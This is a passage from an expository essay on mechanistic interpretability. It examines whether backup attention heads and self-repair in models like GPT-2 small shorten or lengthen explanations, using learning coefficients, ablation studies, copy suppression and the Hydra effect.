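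If $\lambda$ measures description length, a model with a lower value should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues address this with a theorem and experiments. They prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length over a code based on the true distribution of the data is $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded remainder. The sender and receiver both know the network's architecture, and the code gives shorter codewords to functions that occupy more of the parameter space. The proof assumes independent examples from a distribution that the model can match exactly, which is a strong assumption for text.

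A less formal argument links this code to quantization, which means rounding every weight to one of a limited number of values. For a model with $d$ weights and an allowed increase in loss of $\epsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d} \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. For each copy, they looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated $\lambda$ separately, by letting the weights vary near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

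Copies with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed finer rounding. Over a wide range of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so some correlation within each model would be likely anyway. The researchers also excluded copies outside the straight section from the fits.

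Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly showed the expected trend, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. In the test most relevant to redundant heads, Urdshals and colleagues removed random attention heads, retrained the models for 1,000 steps and measured the loss. They did not compare the resulting curves with $\lambda$ because the curves were too uneven. The study therefore provides no evidence that networks with more dispensable heads have lower learning coefficients.

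The estimates also need caution. Lau and colleagues found that their method was accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct values are known from theory. For the Pythia models, the estimates are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. The estimates also change with the method's settings, so the researchers compare values only between training stages of the same model, using the same settings. This makes it hard to say how much any particular copy adds.

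### A number without an explanation

Someone could know the exact learning coefficient of GPT-2 small without knowing that it has name movers. The code in the theorem transmits a working network to a receiver who already has the architecture, and the receiver must then work out how the network operates. So $\lambda$ measures how tightly the data and the architecture together fix the weights. The length of a human-readable explanation is a different quantity, and the two can change in opposite directions. In the case where either parameter is enough, adding the second lowers the complexity by 2.6 nats but lengthens a full account of the mechanism, which has to mention the second parameter and include the fact that either one is enough.

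The measure does depend on the mechanism, however. Murfet and Troiani show that two programs can compute the same function and still have different local geometry, because errors affect them differently. In a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, they found that 24 of 30 possible errors in the code had no effect on the output if they occurred once, and two combinations of the other six canceled out to the same degree. The pattern of sensitive and insensitive directions reflected how the machine worked. *Patterning* (2026) notes that, when several solutions have equal loss, $\lambda$ determines which algorithm Bayesian learning favors.

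But $\lambda$ reduces the full pattern to one number, which loses much of the information in it. It is also unclear whether the solutions with the lowest $\lambda$ are the ones people find easiest to understand. Levine lists a version of this question as an open problem for small networks that add numbers and give the remainder after division. These networks can solve the task with waves of different frequencies, and the problem is to determine whether the simplest solutions always use neurons with a single frequency each. The smallest nontrivial case has nine neurons.

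Levine also notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings, while real networks learn by gradient descent, which follows one path through them. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches of data, which tend to help a network generalize, also lowered the estimated $\lambda$ of an image classifier. That suggests gradient descent somewhat favors simplicity in this sense, but it doesn't show that this bias extends to spare copies.

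## Whether backup heads are really copies

Describing a copied mechanism once shortens the explanation only if the copies match. At 8 bits per weight, the eleven name-copying heads of GPT-2 small take about 1.6 million bits to describe if they are exact copies, and 17.3 million if they have nothing in common. Ablation alone can't show where the real heads fall between these figures, because one part can compensate for the loss of another without working in the same way.

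### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists call it redundancy when parts with the same structure do the same job, and degeneracy when parts with different structures do the same job. Two engines on a boat are redundant, while sails and oars are degenerate. The genetic code is degenerate because several different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* recounts that the biologist Gerald Edelman tried to apply the idea of degeneracy to 22 phenomena, ranging from the genetic code to human communication.

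Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed mathematical measures of degeneracy and redundancy in 1999. *Degeneracy* explains in its account of this work that degenerate parts overlap in some of what they do and are independent in the rest. For example, sails and oars both move a boat, but only the oars work without wind. In simulated neural networks, Tononi and colleagues found that a measure of complexity rose along with degeneracy. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when their firing was strongly correlated, which is the redundant case. Their complexity measure is not a description length, but by either measure, a system of many parts doing exactly the same thing is simple.

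Suppose again that a mechanism takes 1,000 bits to describe and a pointer takes 8. Adding a second identical engine to a boat lengthens its description by 8 bits, while adding oars to a boat with sails lengthens it by about 1,000, because oars and sails share only their purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the boat has a backup can ignore that difference, but a mechanistic explanation is supposed to cover how the parts work.

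### What the eight backups do

An attention head can match another in where it attends but not in what it writes, or the reverse. In GPT-2 small, half of a head's weights determine where it attends and the other half determine what it writes.

Wang and colleagues compared how strongly each of the eight backup heads attended to a name with how much it raised that name's logit. The table below shows how the heads behave in the example sentence, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" occurs twice. The last two columns are illustrative estimates of what each group adds to a description that already includes one name mover.

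| Heads | Behavior | What must be stated again | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much like name movers | Small corrections, ignored here | 0 heads |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both | Where they attend, once for the pair | 0.5 heads |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies that | Where it attends | 0.5 heads |
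| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes negatively | Everything | 1 head |

Adding the first name mover and treating the other two as exact copies of it gives three heads' worth of bits, about 4.7 million, plus pointers. That is three times the figure for exact copies but only 27% of the figure for unrelated heads. The estimate is generous because it assumes that heads that behave alike on these sentences also have matching weights, apart from the choice of internal basis.

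The behavior of head 9.7 is also uncertain. In their main text, Wang and colleagues describe a head that copies the second "John", but in their appendix they report that 9.7 writes negatively. If the appendix is right, and the head lowers the logit of "John", it improves the logit difference without promoting "Mary". That would be a clear case of degeneracy, because raising the logit of the right name and lowering the logit of the wrong one both improve the score.

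A bigger problem with using these descriptions to decide whether the heads are copies is that Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their effect after the knockout but described their behavior before it. Head 11.2 favors the wrong name while the name movers are working, yet it is among the heads that most help the right name once the name movers are knocked out. Its behavior must therefore change, but it may become a good copy of a name mover or help in some other way. Wang and colleagues say they did not thoroughly investigate the diversity in the heads' behavior.

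Other classes in the circuit also contain imperfect copies. Of the four induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 have clear induction patterns on random text, while Wang and colleagues call 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention is weaker or more spread out. They also found a fuzzy duplicate token head, 0.10, which attends to the earlier "John" but also to words in between. The clear induction heads mainly affect what the S-inhibition heads copy, through the S-inhibition heads' values, while the three fuzzy heads affect where the S-inhibition heads attend, through their keys. Describing a fuzzy induction head only as "another induction head" would leave out this difference. The description would need to correct for the fuzzier attention and state the connection separately.

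### The same mechanism in a later layer

A backup could have the same mechanism as a name mover and still behave differently because it sits in a later layer and receives different input. Rushing and Nanda found two pieces of evidence for this. On general text, backup name movers sometimes moved names without any ablation. On the indirect object task, the backups also began moving names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers read.

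The second result suggests that the name movers and the backups differ partly in the input they receive. Both seem to respond to a common signal that a name needs copying, and the name movers come first. If so, a description can describe the copying mechanism once and refer back to it for the backups, and the backups' usual inactivity follows from the output of earlier heads.

Neither result shows that the heads are exact copies. Rushing and Nanda report instances of name moving on general text without saying how often it happens or how closely the heads' outputs match. Their transplant is also drastic, because it is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between the two positions.

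Rushing and Nanda connect these results to what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a guess at the next token. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same task, and the first one whose input shows that the task hasn't been done does it and adds a signal that it is finished. One piece of evidence is head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. When they added the head's own output to its input, the head contributed less to the correct token, and the more they added, the less it contributed.

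If name movers respond to their own output in this way, the description needs only one rule, "copy the name unless it has already been copied", and a pointer to each head that follows it. Someone could test this by feeding a name mover's output back into its input on indirect object sentences and checking whether it stops attending to "Mary". If it kept attending to "Mary", the rule would apply only to the backups, and the description would have to state it separately.

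The hypothesis doesn't cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda say that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be backed up like this, though their evidence is anecdotal. Some tasks may be so basic that a model dedicates particular heads to them.

### Copy suppression

Some of the recovery on the indirect object task comes from the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* explains the behavior in three steps:

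1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The negative head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

On an indirect object sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and partly cancel the prediction. After a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads subtract less because there is less to suppress, and the score partly recovers even though nothing has taken over the copying.

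To measure this contribution, the researchers recorded how much each later head's effect on the logit difference rose after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with input from a sentence containing unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", which supports the claim that the name movers control them.

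The explanation also largely holds outside this task. For 95.7% of the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary, the weights of 10.7 make it attend most strongly to a token when the model is predicting that same token. For 84.7%, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token. When the researchers deleted everything in 10.7 except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over general text. The explanation would need corrections to account for the other 23%.

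Negative heads and name movers both change a name's logit when they attend to that name, but in opposite directions. Negative heads score 98% on Wang and colleagues' copying test when the sign of their output is reversed. A functional description needs one bit to specify the sign. It must specify separately where the heads attend, because an active name mover makes a negative head attend more to the name and a backup head attend less.

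The backups also seem to respond to a different signal. A name mover's output contains a component that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Removing this component from what the later heads received had little effect on most of the backups, so something else in the output must be suppressing them. The researchers did not identify it. Even for the negative heads, the component that predicts "Mary" accounts for only part of the response.

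The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do look like near copies. Both suppress copied words, and ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more, because more of the prediction is left to suppress. Once an explanation has described 10.7 in full, it might be able to cover 11.10 by referring back to that description and listing the differences.

Explaining this 39% of the recovery adds almost no length to an explanation that already includes the negative heads. These heads are active in the intact model, so a good explanation of the circuit has to describe copy suppression anyway, and their response to the ablation follows from that description. This part of the recovery involves no spare copy, so the explanation doesn't need to describe one.

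Some recovery doesn't require another head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. A 2% increase would turn a 10-logit lead into 10.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they warn that the figure is rough. A description has to state the division rule only once for the whole model.

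Some individual MLP neurons also act like the negative heads. If a head raises a logit by 1 and a neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Which neurons do this varies between texts. In one test, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Each such neuron needs its own description, but it is not a copy of the head.

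### One attention rule, different information

Heads in the same layer can share a mechanism more directly, through rank-one pieces that span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for this in the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had decomposed with VPD.

Layer 1, the second of this model's four layers, has six heads. Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others attend to recent tokens. Someone listing the heads might conclude that the layer contains a previous-token head and a few partial copies of it.

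The decomposition shows that one query piece and one key piece produce much of this behavior in all of them. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. Together they raise attention to nearby tokens and lower it or leave it unchanged at longer distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. This is fairly strong evidence for a shared attention rule, because it comes from an intervention as well as from the weights.

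The same heads seem to carry mostly different information. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions in the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to. For a head whose combined value and output matrix is $W$, they calculated $M = W^\top W$ for reading and $M = WW^\top$ for writing. They then compared heads $a$ and $b$ using

$$S = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle}{\|M_a\|\,\|M_b\|},$$

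where the top multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results, and each term below is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Complete overlap gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. If two heads each read 128 directions with equal strength, share 32 of them and have no other overlap, $S$ is 32/128, or 0.25.

Random heads overlap too, so a score above zero doesn't by itself indicate copying. In this model, a head has 128 internal dimensions and the residual stream has 768. The expected score for two random heads is about

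$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143,$$

which is like sharing 18 of 128 directions. A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. For the main comparison, the researchers gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary more, and calculated a separate random baseline by simulation.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the five heads that seemed to take part in the previous-token behavior. Overlap in what the heads read was near or slightly below the random baseline, and overlap in what they wrote was near or slightly above it. The researchers call these deviations very weak. The exception was heads 1 and 2, whose full value-output matrices were more alike than random ones, although the two heads wrote in quite different directions.

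The comparison also covers everything these heads carry, whether or not it comes from the previous token. The shared key piece is active almost everywhere, so restricting the data to tokens where it matters hardly narrows the test. The value and output pieces also spread over several heads, which suggests that the heads' contents are not fully separate.

Still, it makes sense for several heads to attend to the same place, because one head can pass on only 128 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, while five could together pass on up to 640. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the behavior over several heads lets the model read more of the stream than a single head could.

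The attention rule takes far fewer bits to describe than the information the heads carry. Each rank-one piece takes 12,288 bits, so the shared query and key pieces take 24,576 bits together, however many heads use them. The layer also uses 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces, which take almost 4 million bits. If the heads carry different information, few of those pieces are duplicates. Five heads can therefore look like copies on a plot of attention even though almost all of their description has to be written out separately.

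The query piece also works with a different key piece to make heads attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. This key piece is important on 16% of tokens. Some heads attend only to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 can attend much further back. The description reuses the query piece and adds the new key piece and a correction for each head's range.

### Two overlapping detectors

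Two other mechanisms in the same layer overlap but are not copies. Both use a query piece that is active on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". One combines it with a key piece that is active on "it", and so detects phrases such as "it is". The other uses a key piece that is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it", and so detects "there is" and, more weakly, "it is".

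In "it is", either mechanism can direct attention back to the pronoun. In "there is", only the mechanism with the broader key piece works well. In "make it probable", only the detector for "it" responds. Neither mechanism is very precise. For example, the detector for "it" often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Whatever they detect, the two mechanisms pass on similar information. Bushnaq and colleagues list the same four value pieces as the most likely to be important alongside either key piece. A fifth goes only with the broader one. Counting just the pieces named here, the mechanisms have this much in common:

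| | Query pieces | Key pieces | Value pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is" detector | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| "There is" detector | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Both, stated separately | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| Both, with common pieces stated once | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

After the first detector, the second adds two pieces (24,576 bits) instead of seven (86,016 bits). This count leaves out output pieces and weaker connections, so the true saving could be larger or smaller. The count also depends on how VPD divided the weights, which varied a good deal between runs.

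Both detectors operate mainly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. The two heads therefore contain two overlapping mechanisms rather than one each, and a count of heads would miss this structure. Calling head 5 a backup for head 3 would obscure most of what the two heads have in common.

### Similarity in larger models

Research on larger models often compares where heads attend, which is the easiest kind of similarity to measure. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) shows very similar attention patterns for three randomly chosen heads from one layer of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but only on a single text. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) defines a more systematic measure called commonness, which is high when a head attends much like the other heads in its layer. It is calculated by treating each head's attention pattern as a list of numbers,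 computing the cosine similarity between heads in the layer, and averaging the result over many texts.

This kind of score can be high for heads that have little to do with each other. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere, and it often chooses the first token. Suppose that two heads each put 90% of their attention there and the other 10% on one other token, a different one for each head. Their cosine similarity is

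$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99,$$

even though they disagree about every token that might carry information.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds many heads of this sort in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Removing those that attended most to the first token had a negligible effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper attributes this to the heads becoming outlets for surplus attention, which add nearly the same thing to the residual stream every time. A description could cover this idle behavior with one rule and a pointer for each head. But the heads might do something distinctive on text that MMLU doesn't contain, and the description would have to state that separately.

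*ProxyAttn* (2025) describes a way to speed up models on long texts by estimating which parts matter and skipping the rest. The method uses a few representative heads to make these estimates for all the heads. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, one representative was enough for all 32 heads in a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four. At least in these models, heads share much of their rough information about where to look. But each head still uses its own weights on the selected text, so the result doesn't mean that one head could replace 32.

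A fairer comparison of heads would also include the features they extract. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) measures both the distance between heads' attention scores and the similarity of their features. The differential transformer, which subtracts one attention pattern from another, had less redundancy than an ordinary transformer on both measures. Using fewer, wider heads in an ordinary transformer did not have the same effect. How similar heads are therefore depends partly on the architecture, so results from GPT-2 may not apply to other designs.

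Some newer models contain exact copies by design. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but have their own query and output matrices. The Qwen model in *ProxyAttn* has seven query heads for each key head. Describing such a group takes seven query matrices, seven output matrices, one key matrix and one value matrix. That is 16 matrices, compared with 28 for seven separate heads, so the description is 43% shorter even without counting similarities that arose in training.

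None of these measures gives the fraction $d$ by which a backup in GPT-2 small differs from a name mover. Measuring $d$ requires comparing products of the heads' weight matrices, since the raw weights depend on the choice of internal basis. Bushnaq and colleagues' similarity score would be a good start. For two random heads of GPT-2 small, which have 64 internal dimensions, the same formula gives an expected score of 64/833, or about 0.077. If heads 9.9 and 10.10 scored close to that for both reading and writing, their similar behavior on indirect object sentences would be degeneracy, and 10.10 would need a largely separate description. A score near 1 would show that the heads use the same directions, but checking whether they use them in the same way would still require comparing the full value-output and query-key products.

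## Whether an explanation must cover what happens after damage

Suppose head 10.10 of GPT-2 small turned out to be an exact copy of name mover 9.9. An 8-bit pointer to 9.9 would then describe what head 10.10 can do, but not when it does it or how strongly. An explanation that also has to hold after someone damages the model must include those details, though they can largely be left out if it only covers the intact model.

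### Who needs the damaged model explained

Someone who only wants to know why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" on ordinary sentences can ignore any part that is completely dormant. Real backups, however, are slightly active even in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measured a direct contribution of 0.57 logits from the eight backups together, compared with 2.52 from the three name movers. An accurate explanation of the intact model would therefore list the backups as minor contributors.

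Someone who wants to stop the model from copying names can't ignore the backups, since they would take over. Researchers who test explanations by ablation have the same problem, because ablation damages the model and their explanation doesn't cover what happens after damage.

Rushing and Nanda give a reason to doubt that the damaged model is worth explaining. Ablation can produce internal activations that no input would produce, so training did not shape how the model responds to them. Some of the model's behavior after ablation may therefore be an uninteresting accident.

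But people also damage models on purpose, to reduce the computing resources they need. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. These heads do the same job as the name movers. The ten heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's score fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up for 1.16. The rounding was deliberately crude, and a good compression method would do less harm. Still, anyone deciding how far to compress a model has a practical reason to care about compensation.

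### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads $S$ that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name movers. It measures the effect of ablating every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed. The score is the difference:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

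Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when only head $u$ is ablated, and $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the further change from ablating $u$ after $S$ has already been ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. The score is high for a backup head and zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions, however important that head is.

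A small example shows why one measurement may not be enough. Let the support for the right answer be

$$q + (1 - q)\,a,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is not, and $a$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. With the primary present, the total is 1 whatever $a$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does adjusting it slightly. The same is true of an irrelevant part that has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. With the primary gone, the total is simply $a$, so ablating the backup reduces it from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant part still has no effect.

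Gong and colleagues use this example to prove that some scores can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The proof covers any score based only on a part's activation in the intact model, the output's sensitivity to that part, and the effect of ablating it alone. This includes many common scores, but not methods that use weights or attention patterns. They also ranked heads by how much they attend to the right name in the intact model, which identified the backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation did. This ranking works only if one already knows what a name mover looks like, but it shows that backups can be found without ablation.

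### Results on the indirect object task

The main experiment used four random samples of 96 sentences each, all from a single template. The intact model's average margin between the right and wrong names was 2.57 logits. The table shows how much of this margin the model lost.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
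| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual drops. Losing either group does fairly little damage as long as the other remains.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing effects before and after the removal. But only four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

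In another test, they removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, which is good evidence that the backups' response causes part of the recovery.

They also measured how incomplete a circuit is by comparing how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups added, and 0.24 with the method's top eight heads added instead. This measurement covers only one removal, whereas the full completeness test covers every subset of the circuit. A small gap also doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, even though the selection included just one documented backup.

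The eight listed backups account for only part of the compensation. The model keeps about half of its margin even when all eleven heads, the name movers and the backups, are removed. When only the name movers are removed, the direct contribution of the backups rises by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which subtract less when there is less to suppress, but an explanation that covered only the listed backups would still miss about half of the increase in the heads' direct contribution.

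### Results on other models

No one has labeled the backups in other models, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight of them, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They took four induction heads as the known set, used the method to choose ten more, and measured how much worse the model predicted repeated text with all fourteen removed. Removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model, by factors from 1.9 to 22.

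This support is weaker than it looks. Averaged over model families, the factor was 6.7, compared with 6.9 for a gradient method that uses only the intact model. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that other heads don't usually back up induction heads, so this test may not have involved many backups. In a separate check on GPT-2 small, the score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

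### Why the same knockout gives different drops

A drop of 0.28 from 2.57 is about 11%. Wang and colleagues reported a drop of 5% for the same three heads, or about 0.18 from 3.56. At least two differences between the experiments could matter. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average and used 15 templates, while Gong and colleagues set the outputs to zero and used one template.

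Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these kinds of ablation are different doses of one intervention, and that the dose varies from prompt to prompt. If so, there is no reason to expect the same drop. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing also tends to disturb the overall size of the residual stream more. But neither experiment varied the ablation method and the template separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference. Even within Gong and colleagues' work, a separate series of measurements gives a drop of about 0.23. Running both kinds of ablation on the same sentences would be an easy way to separate the effect of the method from that of the template.

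### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation also occurs outside GPT-2 small, and for facts as well as names. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

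In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Attention accounted for more of the response after ablations in early layers than in later ones. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers having a weaker effect, and a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. An explanation of the recovery at that layer would hardly need to mention spare attention heads.

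McGrath and colleagues also asked whether the part responsible for an answer is the one that produces it in the intact model or the one that would produce it if the first were damaged. They suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help answer this question. To measure the length of an explanation, it seems enough to say whether the explanation has to cover the intact model or the damaged one.

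Rushing and Nanda found much less regular repair when they ablated single heads on general text. Repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. For the same head, later parts of the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head had contributed on another, so that the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and doesn't follow simple rules.

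In one model they ablated a head that had only the final normalization step after it, and still saw some repair. Later estimates of this step's share are lower than their rough figure of 30%. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues attributed about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair to normalization. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in the responses they checked. These figures measure different things, but normalization is clearly not what makes backup heads respond. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

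### What became of the dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. One participant gave the same explanation in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an online discussion of a model similar in size to GPT-2 small. Someone replied that GPT-Neo seemed to have some backup heads even though it was thought to have been trained without dropout.

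McGrath and colleagues provided firmer evidence. They found self-repair in a Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout, and declared the hypothesis disproved. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout helped produce the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

As a replacement explanation, they conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that the idea needs further research. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair could instead be a by-product of something else the model does.

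Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary use. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from a layer's input, the layer sometimes wrote part of it back. GPT-2 and Phi lacked this pattern, and the paper tentatively links its absence to dropout. If this is right, dropout may discourage one form of compensation. But the paper cautions that the response to removal may be a separate mechanism, and GPT-2 has backup heads even though it lacks the pattern. The models also differ in much besides dropout, so training the same model with and without it would be a better test.

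### What the activation rule costs

Including a backup lengthens the explanation, which must now describe how the backup copies the name, when it acts and how strongly. If the explanation already describes a name mover, it may only need to refer to that description to cover the copying.

Requiring an explanation to cover what happens after damage adds no length if the explanation contains all the weights, because anyone can delete the name movers, run what is left, and see what the backups do. The requirement adds length only when the explanation replaces the weights with a summary such as "this head copies names", which is what people usually want from an explanation.

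McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair uses a switch. The backup adds nothing while the primary part has its normal value, and supplies the whole missing amount otherwise. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a slope instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is how much a unit supports the right answer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from an earlier, important part. The signal is normal at $\lambda = 1$, missing at 0, and reversed at −1. For example, a unit with $\text{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ opposes the answer by 0.2 in the intact model and supports it by 0.3 once the signal is gone. The same coefficient $\gamma$ applies before and after the damage, so nothing has switched on, and a good explanation of the intact model might already include $\gamma$.

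Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. Of 81 units that the earlier part could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the earlier part could affect followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

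Gong and colleagues' measurements of the eight backups also fit a straight line. They reduced the name movers' output in steps and recorded the average size of the backups' output relative to normal. The last column gives the values on a straight line through the two end points.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Backups' output | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 1.038 |
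| 50% | 1.077 | 1.075 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 1.113 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 1.150 |

A line needs two numbers, a slope and an intercept. If each takes 8 bits and a pointer takes another 8, describing a backup that copies a name mover would take 24 bits, and describing all eight backups would take 192. That is negligible next to the 1.57 million bits of one head's weights, and still small if a mechanism takes only 1,000 bits to state.

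The rule could be much longer if it had to cover every kind of damage. Each backup belongs to a circuit with 25 other heads, which can be removed in $2^{25}$ combinations, or about 34 million. Listing a separate response to each combination for all eight backups would take about 2.1 billion bits, twice the length of GPT-2 small's weights at 8 bits per weight. If the effects of removing different heads add up, each backup needs only 25 slopes and a baseline, or 208 bits.

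There is some evidence that the effects of removing individual heads nearly add up. Gong and colleagues prove that when heads are removed, the change in another head's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with each removed head, each pair of removed heads, and so on. Using only the interactions with single heads, they ranked the backup heads with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full sum. Interactions with pairs and larger groups add little to the ranking, though they might matter more for predicting the size of a response.

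An explanation can cover parts of the recovery without a rule for backups, as with copy suppression in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues traced 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair to suppression heads that subtracted less and 0.14 to normalization. The remaining 0.51 is the net response of all the other heads and MLP layers.

These results make a short rule plausible for the average response on one task, but they don't overturn what Rushing and Nanda found about individual tokens. Ahmad and colleagues fit a line to averages over many prompts, and it holds only within the normal range of the signal, because the response levels off beyond that. A 24-bit rule could be accurate on average over a thousand sentences but badly wrong about a particular one. Someone who needs the exact response on each sentence may have to add so many corrections that the rule is no longer short.

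The corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found present the same difficulty. Their strength grows almost in proportion to what the previous layer wrote, which is a simple rule to state. But a layer cancels some directions in that output almost completely and strengthens others, and listing which ones it cancels and which it strengthens could take far more bits than stating the rule.

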